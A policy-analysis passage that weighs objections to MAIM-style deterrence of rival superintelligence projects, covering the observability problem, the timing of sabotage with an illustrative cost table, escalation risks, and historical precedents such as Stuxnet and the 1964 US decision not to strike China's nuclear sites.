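Jason Ross Arnold objects to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) because a government has to know that a rival is close to a decisive advance before it can act, and the signs may be misleading. A vast data centre might only be serving customers, while the important discovery might be a better training method used on a modest number of chips, as with DeepSeek's V3. Defenders of MAIM can reply that spies and hackers could learn a good deal from AI companies, which are less secure than nuclear programmes. But a company that improved its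 security would look more threatening, even if it only wanted to keep out thieves.

**Timing.** An early attack is easier to carry out but harder to justify. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance, s the chance that sabotage would stop it, and D the harm from being dominated. Sabotage is worth its cost, including the risk of war, only if that cost is below q × s × D. The numbers here are invented:

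| Stage | q | s | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 80% | 8% of D |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25% of D |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 9% of D |

The threat of sabotage is most believable midway through a project, but nobody outside the project can be sure when that is. Sabotage becomes less effective later because models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive. Destroying a data centre would leave its owner with less computing power, but any copy of the model kept elsewhere would survive.

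A cyberattack on a rival's AI data centres could escalate. Data centres also support banks, hospitals and sometimes military systems, so the victim might mistake the attack for the start of a war. The attacker would also risk retaliation in kind. Sabotage can fail to restrain even a much weaker country for long. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme.

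The closest precedent between great powers is the American debate over whether to stop China's nuclear programme, which Burr and Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a study of American records from 1960 to 1964. While negotiating the test ban in Moscow, the American envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

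The United States did not attack China's nuclear weapons programme, even though it could see the programme, feared it and was far stronger than China, which then had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so an American threat to bomb its data centres would be harder to believe, and so would a Chinese threat against American ones. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but more likely to delay a project than to end it.

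Fear of sabotage might still make a government hesitate to announce a national project to build superintelligence, but it could equally lead the government to hide the project, spread it across many sites and rush to finish it. For threats to work without provoking that reaction, each country would need reliable information about what the other was building and confidence that its rival would leave ordinary data centres alone. The two countries could use the same information to check compliance with a treaty.
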